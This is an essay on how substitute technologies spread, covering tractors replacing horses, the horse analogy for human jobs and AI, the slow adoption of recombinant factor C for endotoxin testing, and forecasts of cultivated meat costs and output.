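The first petrol tractors were huge. They could plough, harrow and drive a threshing machine by belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced model. In 1924 the Farmall became the first that could work among row crops, and it could also power the implement it towed. Rubber tyres, introduced on new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Farmers adopted these improvements quickly, and general-purpose tractors rose from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940.

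Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that tractors spread rapidly in the few uses they suited at first, but could not spread further until designers made them more versatile. Counting only the farms with tractors would have missed this limit. In 1940, four fifths of those farms still kept horses or mules, mostly because the tractor could not yet do every job.

Olmstead and Rhode found, using state data from 1920 to 1959, that a state with 10% more cropland per farm had about 8% higher odds of tractor ownership, where the odds are the ratio of farms with tractors to farms without. But tractors also made farms bigger. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, on average 120 acres each. Many others ploughed for their neighbours for a fee. Earlier studies had calculated the acreage at which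 a tractor paid for itself and compared it with the size of existing farms, which treated farm size as fixed even though tractor buyers were changing it.

Growth in farm size explains only about 8% of the rise in the log odds of tractor ownership. Falling tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explain another 22%. Most of the rest is a general change over time whose causes cannot be separated with the data, though it probably includes better tractors and farmers' growing familiarity with them.

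As machines displaced horses, the price of horses fell, and so did the price of hay and oats, because there were fewer horses to feed. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value after inflation. Cheaper horses helped delay the adoption of tractors in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the price of horses halved between 1920 and 1925, even though only 1.3% of farms there had tractors in 1925. Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to southern buyers.

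Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether farmers were really slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent any machine or animal and always choose the most profitable mixture, unhindered by ignorance, credit limits or habit. Given each year's actual prices, wages and tractor quality, the model reproduces the S-shaped rise in tractor numbers. Adoption was delayed because tractors were still improving, with average quality more than doubling between 1920 and 1955, and because horses need a lot of human labour, which stayed cheap for decades. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s. Holding wages at their 1910 level leaves the model with about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s, and holding tractor quality at its 1910 level produces a severe shortfall.

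The model fits the number of tractors better than the number of horses, which it predicts would fall faster after 1940 than it did. Manuelli and Seshadri also set the model's parameters to match the first and last years, and they averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge partly substitutes for including adjustment costs. Their result therefore shows that slow adoption doesn't prove farmers were stubborn, but it doesn't show that every farmer switched at the right time.

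The two accounts disagree about horse prices. Holding these prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference in Manuelli and Seshadri's model, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one. But their experiment covers the whole country and doesn't change feed prices, so cheap horses and cheap feed together could still have slowed the South's switch to tractors.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1920

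In 1920 the number of horses on farms was close to its peak, and fewer than 4% of farms had a tractor. The best evidence that horses would be replaced was in the breeding records. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one. When this ratio falls, breeding is less profitable, and a lasting 10% fall reduced the number of foals per horse by 7 to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys) peaked around 1915 and typically fell by more than two thirds within ten years. By the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30% of the power that farmers were adding.

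The US Department of Agriculture interpreted the same figures as a sign of a coming shortage of work animals and, as Time reported, advised farmers to breed more mares. In 1931 the department noted that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the herd. The shortfall of 650,000 was 3.4% of the herd of 18.9 million. Projecting a decline of 3.4% a year would have given a forecast of about 13.3 million animals by 1940, close to the 13.9 million that the census counted.

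This method works for any long-lived incumbent, such as an orchard or a dairy herd. But it forecasts the number of animals rather than the work they do, and horses and mules stayed on farms after most of their work had gone. Csorba reports that in 1956 about 15% of the remaining horses and mules did no farm work, and two thirds of the farms that worked theirs did so on fewer than ten days a year.

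Forecasting the tractor's share was harder. If tractors spread slowly because machines were improving and wages were changing, as Manuelli and Seshadri argue, a forecaster in 1920 needed to predict both. Tractor prices would not have helped, since they were about the same in real terms in the 1920s and the 1940s, and no one could have foreseen that wages would halve and then double. A sensible forecaster would have listed the jobs horses did, asked which improvement would let a tractor do each one, and given a wide range of dates.

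By 1930, a curve would have been useful. A Fisher–Pry line through the power shares for 1920 and 1930 reaches 79% in 1940 and 90% in 1945. The actual share was 65% in 1940 and reached 90% in about 1952, after the Depression had slowed sales. The line therefore reaches 90% about seven years too early, which is a small error for this subject. The takeover time was about 32 years.

### The dispute about human labour

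The economist Wassily Leontief feared that machines would make workers obsolete, as they had horses. Horses were still indispensable in 1910, after decades of rapid technical progress, but were obsolete fifty years later. His warning looked sound in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10% after rising from one business cycle to the next. But the upward trend stopped there, and most economists came to treat the analogy as a failed prediction.

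Jones revives the comparison with horses by claiming that engines improved steadily, by about 20% a decade, and that horses were unaffected for most of that time, until engines quite suddenly became their equals. The claim of steady improvement is roughly right. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) gives steam engines an efficiency of 0.5% in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900, an average increase of 28% a decade. But engines stayed out of the fields for reasons other than efficiency. A tractor had to be small, manoeuvrable and reliable, and it used a different kind of engine.

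How suddenly engines replace horses depends on how readily buyers substitute one for the other. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate the elasticity of substitution between tractors and horses at about 5.5. With that elasticity, the earlier formula for takeover time implies that the relative cost of tractor work fell by about 2.5% a year during the 32-year takeover on American farms. At the same rate of progress, an elasticity of 20 would have shortened the takeover to nine years. Steady progress can therefore produce an abrupt replacement if the elasticity is high enough.

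The usual reply to Leontief is comparative advantage. A worker who is worse than a machine at everything is still less bad at some things, and can do those while the machine does the rest. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued from this that most workers would still have useful tasks. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But if hauling pays 3 cents a ton-mile, that extra hauling earns the owner only 30 cents, and if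 the horse costs 40 cents a day to keep, the owner is better off without it.

Comparative advantage guarantees that workers have something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. This seems to me the decisive argument against using comparative advantage to prove that mass unemployment is impossible.

Meanwhile, the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which should have made horses cheaper to keep. But people also had to feed, groom and harness them. Olmstead and Rhode report that this work took 792 million hours on American farms in 1944, or about 63 hours for each horse and mule. When farm wages doubled in the 1940s, the cost of this labor doubled too.

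In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that people are in a better position than horses were. He says that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better at every task by about the same margin, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. He adds that people can use new tools, invent new tasks and own the machines, and that they will spend some of the gains on things other people make. He accepts that wages could still fall if robots with human-like intelligence stayed fairly expensive, replaced many workers and added little to growth.

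His account of the horse is too simple. Early tractors could plough but not cultivate, so they were far from perfect substitutes for horses, yet they replaced them once the machines improved. Horses had also gained from human investment for centuries, as the canal shows. Still, the estimates support his view of how much the cases differ. He puts the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers at just under 2, well below the 5.5 for tractors and horses. Nobody has a comparable figure for people and a machine that could do all their work.

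### What can be tested

Economists can check several parts of the analogy against data on workers. They can measure what share *s* of an occupation's work machines do, whether demand for the output grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *s*), and whether displaced workers find new tasks at similar pay. They can also track new entrants, because employers may stop hiring beginners while keeping experienced staff, just as breeders cut back long before farmers got rid of their horses.

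Passing these tests is weak reassurance about the distant future. Horses would have passed most of them in 1900, when their numbers were rising and each new machine had created more work for them. We cannot tell from the history of horses whether or when a general substitute for human labour will arrive.

The horse analogy also can't show what would happen to people after machines replaced their work. Horses owned nothing and had no vote, and breeders decided how many were born. Their numbers fell mostly because breeders produced fewer foals, whereas employers don't control the number of people in that way. The closer human parallel is a fall in wages or employment, and its consequences would depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared the income.

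Tabarrok also expects a lasting market for things that buyers value because people made them. Horses are a rough comparison, since some buyers want a horse and would not accept a substitute. In January 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them kept for recreation. That was about a fifth of the number at work and in pasture in 1910.

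## What delays a substitute that works

Engineered cells make human insulin, the cheese enzyme chymosin and recombinant factor C, three proteins that can each replace a product taken from animals. Factor C detects endotoxins, bacterial fragments that can cause fever or fatal shock if they get into an injected drug. Drug companies have traditionally tested for them with an extract of horseshoe crab blood. All three proteins worked before they went on sale, but only insulin and chymosin have taken over from the animal products. The early market shares for those two are rough.

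| | Human insulin | Chymosin | Factor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal source | Pancreases of pigs and cattle | Stomachs of young calves | Blood of horseshoe crabs |
| Shown to work | 1978 | Early 1980s | Between 1995 and 2001 |
| First sale | 1982 | 1990 | 2003 |
| Use | Most British users by about 1990; pork insulin ended in the US in 2006 | About 60% of American hard cheese by the late 1990s, over 80% a decade later | 10 to 15 of the top 50 drug companies had started by 2025 or soon after |
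| Price against the incumbent | Higher at launch | Lower | Disputed |
| Who had to agree | Drug regulators, doctors, patients | Food regulators, cheesemakers | Regulators, the bodies that set official test methods, every drug company |

All three reached the market within about a decade of first working, so the difference in how quickly they were adopted arose after first sale. Price does not explain it, because human insulin spread despite costing more than animal insulin. Strict regulation does not explain it either, because human insulin needed clinical trials and still spread faster than factor C, which is never given to a patient.

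The number of times someone had to prove that the product worked explains the delay better. Eli Lilly proved it once for insulin, and any doctor could then prescribe it. Pfizer did the same for chymosin, and cheesemakers could use it in their existing vats. Drug companies that wanted to use factor C had to repeat much of the proof themselves, often for each drug. An approval that costs $20 million can serve every buyer. But if 2,000 drugs each need a $50,000 study, the total is $100 million, and hundreds of managers must separately decide that it is worth the trouble.

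Commercial interests differed too. Lilly dominated the American market for animal insulin, so it could move its own customers to the new product and eventually withdraw the old one. Cheesemakers wanted another source of rennet because calf stomachs were scarce and the fungal enzymes they already used could make cheese bitter. Three cases can't separate these causes cleanly, but they suggest that forecasters should ask who has to repeat the proof that a substitute works and what that person gains by doing so.

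### Factor C since 2003

Tsang's *Horseshoe Crabs Break Free from Biomedical Testing* traces the factor C test to Singapore in the 1980s, where embryos in the national IVF programme were dying and the microbiologist Bow Ho suspected endotoxin. Crab-blood kits were too expensive, so he and Jeak Ling Ding set out to clone the crab's gene for factor C, the protein that starts the clotting reaction. Tsang dates the cloning to 1995 and a working test to 2001. Lonza, which also makes the crab-blood test, began selling the new test in 2003.

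There is no longer any serious doubt that the substitute, factor C, works. Maloney, Phelan and Simmons (2018), in *Saving the horseshoe crab*, reviewed ten studies and found factor C equal to or better than the crab test in all of them. Two of the three reviewers work for Revive & Restore, a conservation group that campaigns for the switch, and sellers of factor C ran some of the studies. But the largest study, which involved fourteen drug manufacturers and 21 laboratories, reached the same result.

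Maloney and colleagues blame the slow start partly on an exclusive patent that lasted until 2018. Drug companies did not want to depend on one supplier for an essential safety test, and regulators hesitated to endorse a method that only one company sold. But the patent can't be the whole explanation. According to *Outstanding Contributions of LAL Technology to Pharmaceutical and Medical Science*, two German companies launched kits based on other crab species, and one of the ten studies had already compared three commercial versions in 2014.

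The other obstacle was validation. A company using an official test method only has to verify that it works with its own product and equipment, but a company using an unofficial method must also validate it by showing that its results are reliable. The FDA accepted factor C in 2012, but only as an alternative that needed validation. Lilly began collecting data in 2013, and in 2018 its migraine drug Emgality became the first FDA-approved drug tested with factor C.

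However, that obstacle didn't apply to most tests. Maloney and colleagues report that manufacturers could switch the testing of water and other common materials without an onerous regulatory process, and that doing so would remove 90% of large manufacturers' demand for the crab test. Industry experts estimated the 90% figure, but even if the true figure were half that, a lot of the delay would have been avoidable.

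Drug companies had little to gain by switching. Suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year and a new test saves $100,000 a year. If switching carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of holding up sales for six months, the expected loss is $500,000, or five years of savings. The savings are also uncertain. Maloney and colleagues called factor C's price competitive, and Lilly says the test has been cost-effective. But *The yield of Limulus amoebocyte lysate (LAL)* says factor C costs more than the crab test, and that laboratories using the simplest version of the crab test would have to buy plate readers.

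The crab test spread faster when it was the substitute for injecting samples into rabbits and watching for fever. Researchers had developed the technique by 1970, it entered the US Pharmacopeia in 1980, and it had mostly replaced rabbits by about 1990, according to *Comparison of LAL and rFC Assays*. A company that switched from rabbits to the crab test no longer had to keep the animals, whereas switching to factor C replaces one laboratory reagent with another.

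### Getting into the rule book

A pharmacopoeia is an official collection of test methods and quality standards for medicines. The European dates below come from the trade journal APR (2022), from *Test for bacterials Endotoxin*, and from *Recombinant factor C* (2020) and *Ph. Eur. allows the use of recombinant factor C* (2023), both by EDQM, the European Pharmacopoeia's publisher. Most of the American dates come from Tsang.

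| Year | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Experts start discussing factor C | |
| 2012 | | FDA accepts it as an alternative, with validation |
| 2016 | Guidelines mention it as an alternative | |
| 2019 | | Efforts to update the pharmacopoeia begin |
| 2020 | A separate chapter describes it | |
| 2023 | Standards for pharmaceutical water allow it | Drafting of a new chapter begins |
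| 2025 | | The new chapter becomes official |
| 2027 | It becomes one of seven official methods | |

Inclusion in the pharmacopoeia did not always make the test easier to use. After the 2020 European chapter, companies no longer had to validate factor C in general. But using it where a product's official standard prescribed the crab test still counted as using an alternative method, as BioPharm International's *EDQM Publishes New General Chapter in European Pharmacopoeia Supplement 10.3* explains. From 1 January 2027, a company will need only the checks described in the main chapter, according to EDQM. Factor C will then have equal status with the crab test, 21 years after the first discussions.

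The American chapter, official since May 2025, does less. It covers factor C and a newer reagent that copies the crab's whole clotting reaction, but USP's *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption* (2024) says both are still considered alternatives to the crab test. Charles River, which bleeds crabs for its own tests, has warned customers not to mistake the chapter for total regulatory acceptance. The company has an interest in giving that warning, but USP's wording supports it. Tsang attributes the failure of earlier American attempts to internal politics, lingering doubts and the interests of companies that sell the crab test.

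The European, Japanese and United States pharmacopoeias also try to keep their methods the same, so that a company can test a drug once and sell it in all three markets. In April and May 2026 they signed a new version of their shared text, the Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group's *Bacterial Endotoxins Test* (2026), which adds factor C for Europe only. A company that sells one drug in all three markets therefore still has a reason to keep using crab blood.

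Elizabeth Bennett of Revive & Restore told Tsang that 10 to 15 of the top 50 drug companies had started using synthetic tests. That is 20 to 30% of the companies, but the synthetic share of tests is probably lower, because a company counts as soon as it starts using them. Maloney and colleagues put the American catch at about 500,000 crabs a year in 2018, while Tsang gives more than a million for the industry. If the two figures cover the same fishery, the industry's use of crabs has roughly doubled. A shortage isn't about to force the change either. *Feds deny ESA protections for crabs with blood used by humans* (Doyle, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US government refused to protect the Atlantic horseshoe crab as an endangered species, citing improvement in most regional populations.

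### Waiting for equipment to wear out

Insulin and chymosin are used up, so buyers could change at their next order. When a substitute needs a new machine, building or vehicle, owners usually wait until the old one wears out. If equipment lasts *N* years, its ages are evenly spread and every replacement is the new kind, the new kind's share of the stock after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *t*/*N*, until it reaches 100%.

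If each unit lasts 20 years, replacing half the stock takes 10 years and replacing 90% takes 18, however good the new technology is. The takeover time, from 10% to 90%, is 16 years. If only 60% of replacements use the new technology, its share after 10 years is 30%.

Machines don't all fail at the same age. If each has a 5% chance of retirement every year, the average life is about 20 years, but replacing half the stock takes 13.5 years and replacing 90% takes 45. The new kind's share rises faster in a growing market because the extra machines can all be of the new kind. If every machine lasts 20 years and the stock grows by 3% a year, old machines fall to half their original number after ten years while the total rises by 34%, so the new kind makes up 63% of the stock.

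Sales figures can therefore make a substitution look much further along than it is. If the new kind's share of *sales* follows a logistic curve and reaches half in 2035, its share of the *stock* reaches half in 2045, assuming the stock stays the same size and each unit lasts 20 years. With a lifespan of *N* years, the lag is *N*/2 years.

Owners will scrap working equipment if the new kind is cheap enough. They have already paid for the old machine, so they compare its running cost with the full cost of a new one. Suppose the old machine costs $10 per unit of output to run, and the new one costs $4 per unit to run and $5 per unit to buy. Replacing the old machine saves $1 per unit. If the new machine costs $7 per unit to buy, its full cost is $11, and the owner waits.

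Approved drugs are also like a stock of equipment, because each one's paperwork specifies a safety test. Suppose a company sells 100 drugs, each for 20 years, and replaces five a year. If it uses factor C for every new drug but doesn't change the test for existing ones, only a quarter of its drugs will use factor C after five years. Revive & Restore sensibly asks companies about new and existing products separately for its public scorecards.

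### Missing complements and improving incumbents

A new machine may also depend on products that other companies have not yet perfected, which Adner and Kapoor (2016) call complements in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*. An electric car, for instance, needs charging stations, and without them a driver can't get the performance the engineers built into it. Meanwhile, the old technology may keep improving, partly because its own complements do. Combining these two conditions gives four predictions, which they tested on ten generations of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips, from 1972 to 2009.

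| Complements the new technology lacks | Room for the old one to improve | Predicted pace | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Fastest | Four cases, 3 years on average |
| Few | Much | Intermediate; both coexist | One case, 7 years |
| Many | Little | Long delay, then a rush | Two cases; neither took over |
| Many | Much | Slowest | Three cases, over 11 years on average; one had not taken over |

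The years run from a new generation's first sale until it outsold the previously dominant one. Every new generation could print finer detail than the old one when it went on sale, so performance alone can't explain the differences in how long this took.

One generation of chip-printing machines, which used shorter-wavelength light, took eleven years. It needed a new light-sensitive coating for the chips, and engineers were still working hard on it six years after the first machine was sold. In the same period, a better mask, the stencil that carries the circuit pattern, let the older machines print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500.

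The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only ten cases are spread across four categories. Adner and Kapoor also measured how much room the old machines had to improve by how much they later improved, which nobody can know in advance. Two technologies never saw the rapid adoption predicted for them, because a newer machine that needed few new complements overtook both. Still, forecasts that ignored these conditions did badly. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that industry roadmaps predicted new machines would reach the mainstream in three to five years, but that more often than not they took twice as long or never got there.

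The idea of complements also applies well to biological substitutes. Human insulin worked in ordinary syringes, but factor C needed plate readers and, above all, an official method. Adner and Kapoor deliberately left regulation and standards out of their test, so counting the official method as a complement extends their theory beyond what they tested.

The biological process can improve too. In the early 1980s the Danish company Novo learned to convert pig insulin into human insulin by changing one amino acid, which kept pigs in use as a source of insulin for several more years. Ordinary crab extract can give a false alarm when a sample contains certain sugars from fungi or plants. Factor C doesn't have this fault, but makers now sell versions of the extract that don't react to those sugars either. Researchers have also tried collecting the crabs' blood in a caffeine solution to get more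 extract from it.

The theory fits less well where buyers don't want better performance. Chipmakers always wanted finer detail, but a drug company gains little from a more precise test once the existing one satisfies the regulator. The biological material being replaced may also be a by-product, as pig pancreases are, so its price can fall a long way before suppliers stop selling it.

### Replacing animal tests

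Governments are now setting dates for replacing whole animals in safety testing. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception rather than the norm in preclinical safety testing within three to five years, beginning with antibody drugs. Britain's November 2025 strategy has narrower targets. It aims to end animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin sensitisation by the end of 2026, end botulinum toxin tests on mice by 2027, and reduce some studies on dogs and monkeys by 2030.

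As of October 2026, none of these deadlines has passed. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would shorten or remove six-month monkey studies for some antibodies, which is progress but does not meet the target. The phrase "the exception rather than the norm" is also hard to score. A forecaster could instead ask whether fewer than half of the antibody drugs approved in 2030 will have had a six-month monkey study.

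Europe has already completed one such replacement. In early 2022 APR reported that removing the rabbit fever test from the European Pharmacopoeia would take about five years. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Endotoxin testing milestone reached with European Pharmacopoeia's animal shift* reports that the test was gone by 1 January 2026, so the removal stayed within that estimate. Citeline's *EU Pharmacopoeia Meets New Milestone* adds that two other general animal tests, for histamine and for substances that lower blood pressure, were removed at the same time.

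That schedule was easier to keep than the FDA's. The pharmacopoeia controlled the text it was changing, and most companies had given up rabbits decades earlier. The change also did not end the use of animals in testing, because companies can still use crab blood for the endotoxin test, one of the two permitted replacements. The FDA can change what it asks for, but it can't make companies trust new methods or other countries accept the results. Applying Kapoor's doubling to the FDA's plan gives 2031 to 2035. Chipmaking is a distant comparison, but that range is a more sensible starting point than the official one.

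### Converting delays into years

The first step is to list the delays and work out which can run at the same time. Suppose a cell-based test first matches an animal test at the start of 2027. Collecting data and getting an official chapter takes ten years. Laboratories need four years to buy equipment, but they can do this during those ten years, so it adds no delay. New European texts take effect nine months after publication, according to *New Ph. Eur. Publication Schedule*. If products last 20 years and only new ones use the new test, half of all products will use it ten years after the text takes effect. The delays total 20.75 years, so the test would reach half of products in late 2047.

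Shortening any delay on the critical path makes that date earlier. If companies also convert 5% of their remaining old products each year, the last stage takes a little over six years instead of ten, and the date becomes early 2044. Buying the equipment in two years instead of four doesn't change the date.

When several regulators must accept a substitute test, acceptance is complete only when the slowest one agrees. If each of three regulators has a 50% chance of accepting the test by 2037, and they decide independently, the chance that all three accept it by then is 12.5%. The median date for all three is the year by which each has a 79% chance of accepting it, because 0.79 cubed is about one half. Regulators influence one another, so the median probably lies between 2037 and that year.

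Adding up the slowest plausible value for every delay makes the late end of the forecast range much too late, since the delays will rarely all be that long. If two independent delays have standard deviations of five and three years, the standard deviation of their sum is about 5.8 years rather than eight. A ban, such as those some American states have placed on cultivated meat, has no typical length and needs its own probability.

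A waiting time taken from past substitutions already includes delays like these, so adding them would count them twice. The median of 43 years from first demonstration to half the job, for example, includes the time that dairy laws held back margarine and the time farmers took to change fertiliser. A forecaster who starts from such a figure should adjust it only where the new case differs from the old ones, adding years if every user must repeat the proof and subtracting them if buyers can switch at their next order.

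## A complete forecast: cultivated meat

Companies now sell a little meat grown from animal cells, as Churchill imagined, but sales are too small and recent to fit a substitution curve to. To estimate how much people will eat in 2050, a forecaster has to combine separate estimates of parity, ceiling and speed while keeping the uncertainty in each.

### From parity to share

The forecaster lists several possible dates for cost parity and gives each a probability, along with a probability that parity never comes. Each date then gets its own logistic curve. If parity comes in year *d*, the curve reaches its midpoint *m* years later, the ceiling is *L* and the takeover time is *T*, then the share in year *t* is

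*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + 81^((*d* + *m* − *t*)/*T*)).

Multiplying each date's share by its probability and adding up the results gives the mean share.

Suppose a substitute has a ceiling of 40%, a midpoint 15 years after parity and a takeover time of 20 years. Suppose also that it is equally likely to reach parity in 2030, 2040, 2050 or never.

| Parity | Probability | Share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
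| 2030 | 25% | 30% |
| 2040 | 25% | 10% |
| 2050 | 25% | 1.4% |
| Never | 25% | 0% |

Parity by 2050 is 75% likely, but the mean share in that year is only about 10%, because a substitute that has just become competitive hasn't had time to spread. The zero in the last row is slightly too low, since a few buyers will usually pay extra.

The mean alone leaves out most of the information in the table. There is a one-in-four chance that the share is 30% and an even chance that it is below 2%. A farmer deciding whether to build a new chicken shed needs those two probabilities more than the mean.

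The estimates may also depend on one another. A product that becomes cheap early is probably a good one, so its ceiling may be higher too. If the ceiling is 60% after parity in 2030, 40% after parity in 2040 and 20% after parity in 2050, the average ceiling is still 40%, but the mean share rises from 10% to 14%.

The same thing happens within the estimate of parity. As with the fermentation plant, three independent advances with a 70% chance each have a 34% chance of all happening. Suppose instead that all three depend on whether investors keep paying for research. Each has a 90% chance if they do and 50% if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each advance still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all three rises to 43%.

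### The record of predictions

Predictions of when cultivated meat will arrive have nearly always been too optimistic. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan (2021) collected 273 public predictions for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Journalists at Mother Jones had already compiled 186 of them, mostly from companies that grow the meat and a handful of researchers. By 2021, the dates for 84 predictions had passed, and nine of those were right. Another 40 predictions were due at the end of that year and also looked likely to be wrong.

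Sixty-five of the 84 predictions concerned when a product would reach the market. These included all nine correct ones, and the other 56 named too early a date. The nine are less impressive than they sound, because three said only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, and one came from Eat Just, which announced in December 2020 that it would sell a chicken nugget that week. Nobody in the collection correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead.

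The collection is not a random sample, and many of the predictions were vague enough to count as either right or wrong. But if the vagueness had only added random error, some predictions would have been too late, and Dullaghan found none that were.

Nobody seems to have published a later count, although the dates of most predictions still open in 2021 have since passed. Of the 273 predictions, 28 were about price parity. Three of those had failed by 2021, and most of the others were for years between 2024 and 2031. The ones for 2024 and 2025 look wrong too, because in November 2026 the Californian company Upside Foods was claiming only that its product, which is made partly from plants, matched the price of premium organic chicken.

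One of the nine successes shows that a correct prediction can be of little use. In December 2018, the Israeli company Aleph Farms said its steak would not be on sale for at least two years. *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the company now plans to launch it in Singapore restaurants in 2027, more than eight years after that statement.

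A forecaster could start by giving a company's announced launch date about a 14% chance (nine out of 65) of being met. Aleph's 2027 date deserves much better odds because the company already has the regulator's approval.

### The cost of a kilogram

Producers grow the cells in a bioreactor, a sterile tank filled with a liquid growth medium. The medium contains sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein) and small amounts of growth factors, which are proteins that make the cells multiply. The cost of a kilogram of meat depends mainly on how pure these ingredients must be, how much medium the cells use, how densely they can grow and how much the tanks cost.

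In the best-known cost study, the engineer David Humbird estimated the cost of meat from unmodified animal cells at more than $200 a kilogram, although his final estimates were lower. A rival, industry-backed study by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft was more optimistic. In *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022), Neil Dullaghan and Linch Zhang judged Humbird's work very high quality and concluded from it that competitive cultivated meat "needs everything to go right". They thought CE Delft had described some of what would have to go right without giving much evidence that it was possible. Neither is a specialist, but they found a conceptual error in the CE Delft study, which CE Delft corrected.

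The larger dispute is over ingredients, as the two studies' estimates of the cost of a factory did not differ much. Humbird assumed that cells need amino acids of pharmaceutical purity, which alone would cost about $19 per kilogram of meat. Producers reply that they will use food or animal-feed grades, or break down plant protein into a mixture of amino acids. The feed company Nutreco claims that its own grade works just as well. Lysine, one of the amino acids, costs €3 a kilogram in feed grade and €227 in pharmaceutical grade.

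The amount of medium matters as much as its price. Suppose a kilogram of cells needs 20 litres of medium. At $2 a litre, a price that the company SuperMeat has claimed, the medium costs $40. If the price falls to 20 cents a litre, the medium costs $4. Using a tenth as much medium at $2 a litre would also reduce the cost to $4.

Dullaghan and Zhang also listed requirements for the equipment. The price of a 20,000-litre bioreactor would need to fall from about $778,000 to $60,000, partly by doing without the cleanrooms that drug makers use. Cells would have to fill more than a quarter of the tank's volume, which is about the limit in Humbird's analysis. The company Future Meat claimed 36% in a much smaller plant.

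Future Meat also claimed to make a product for between $3.50 and $16 a kilogram, though the cost may have been closer to $30 including buildings, equipment and labour. The company later changed its name to Believer Meats and closed in late 2025. The closure is some evidence against the claim, though not proof, because a company that could make meat that cheaply should have found it easier than most to raise money.

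New cost studies seem to have widened the range of estimates "dramatically", according to The Unjournal (2026), a group that commissions public reviews of research. In May 2026 it held an online workshop with 24 participants. Its *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) shows that they were still debating much the same assumptions: the price of the medium, the use of food-grade or pharmaceutical-grade equipment, and how densely cells can grow. In the workshop's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026), Zhuoran Du of the University of New South Wales put the cost in 2036 at $50 a kilogram, with an 80% chance of falling between $30 and $80. Even the low end of this one person's range is several times the wholesale price of ordinary chicken.

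Purity also affects the environmental argument for cultivated meat. In a 2024 study, Risner and colleagues found that it could cause 4 to 25 times as much warming as beef if its ingredients need pharmaceutical-grade purification. In that case, the product would lose one of its main attractions to buyers as well as its chance of being cheap.

### The Rethink Priorities panel

In autumn 2021, Dullaghan and Zhang paid five highly ranked forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and one cultivated-meat scientist to spend 15 hours each on a set of 29 questions. The panellists could not see one another's answers. Dullaghan and Zhang added their own forecasts and combined all eight.

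The main questions were about how many tonnes of cultivated meat would be sold in any 12-month period before the end of a given year. A product counted only if more than 51% of its meat came directly from animal cells.

| Tonnes a year | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| Over 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| Over 10 million | Not asked | 3% | 18% |
| Over 50 million | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

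The world produces about 545 million tonnes of meat and seafood a year, so 100,000 tonnes is less than 0.02%. Fifty million tonnes would be 5 to 7% of the demand that Dullaghan and Zhang expected in 2051. They asked about tonnes rather than prices because a company with investors' money can sell small amounts at a loss. When they added a requirement that the average wholesale price be below $10 a kilogram, the chance of selling 100,000 tonnes by 2031 fell from 15% to 6%.

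All the probabilities assume that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, does not arrive first. Zhang later said that this condition should have been more prominent, because readers could mistake the results for an overall forecast.

The combined figures don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. On the production questions, their highest and lowest answers were on average 48 percentage points apart. One forecaster gave 100,000 tonnes by 2051 a 92% chance unless the technology proved as difficult as nuclear fusion. Another thought the obstacles Humbird identified were daunting and said an animal is already a "pretty well-optimized bioreactor".

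Their underlying disagreement was about how machines replace living things. Optimists pointed to insulin and synthetic fibres as evidence that engineers can eventually match or beat any biological process. Pessimists replied that the successful substitutes did the job in a new way. Cars use wheels instead of legs, but a cultivated meat producer still has to keep animal cells alive, and must do so without the animal's immune system, blood supply and waste disposal. This is a good reason to be cautious about comparisons with cars or solar panels. It is less persuasive against insulin, because drug makers also produce that in living cells, although they use microbes, which grow quickly and need much simpler food than animal cells.

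### Was the panel too pessimistic?

The Unjournal later commissioned two evaluations of the forecast, one from an economist and forecaster and the other from a biologist who works on growing animal cells for food. Both thought some of Dullaghan and Zhang's choices had made the results too pessimistic.

The panel was small, had only one outside specialist and did not discuss its answers. Discussion often improves forecasts, although it can produce agreement without accuracy, as the RAND surveys showed. A small panel makes the results less reliable but does not by itself make them too low.

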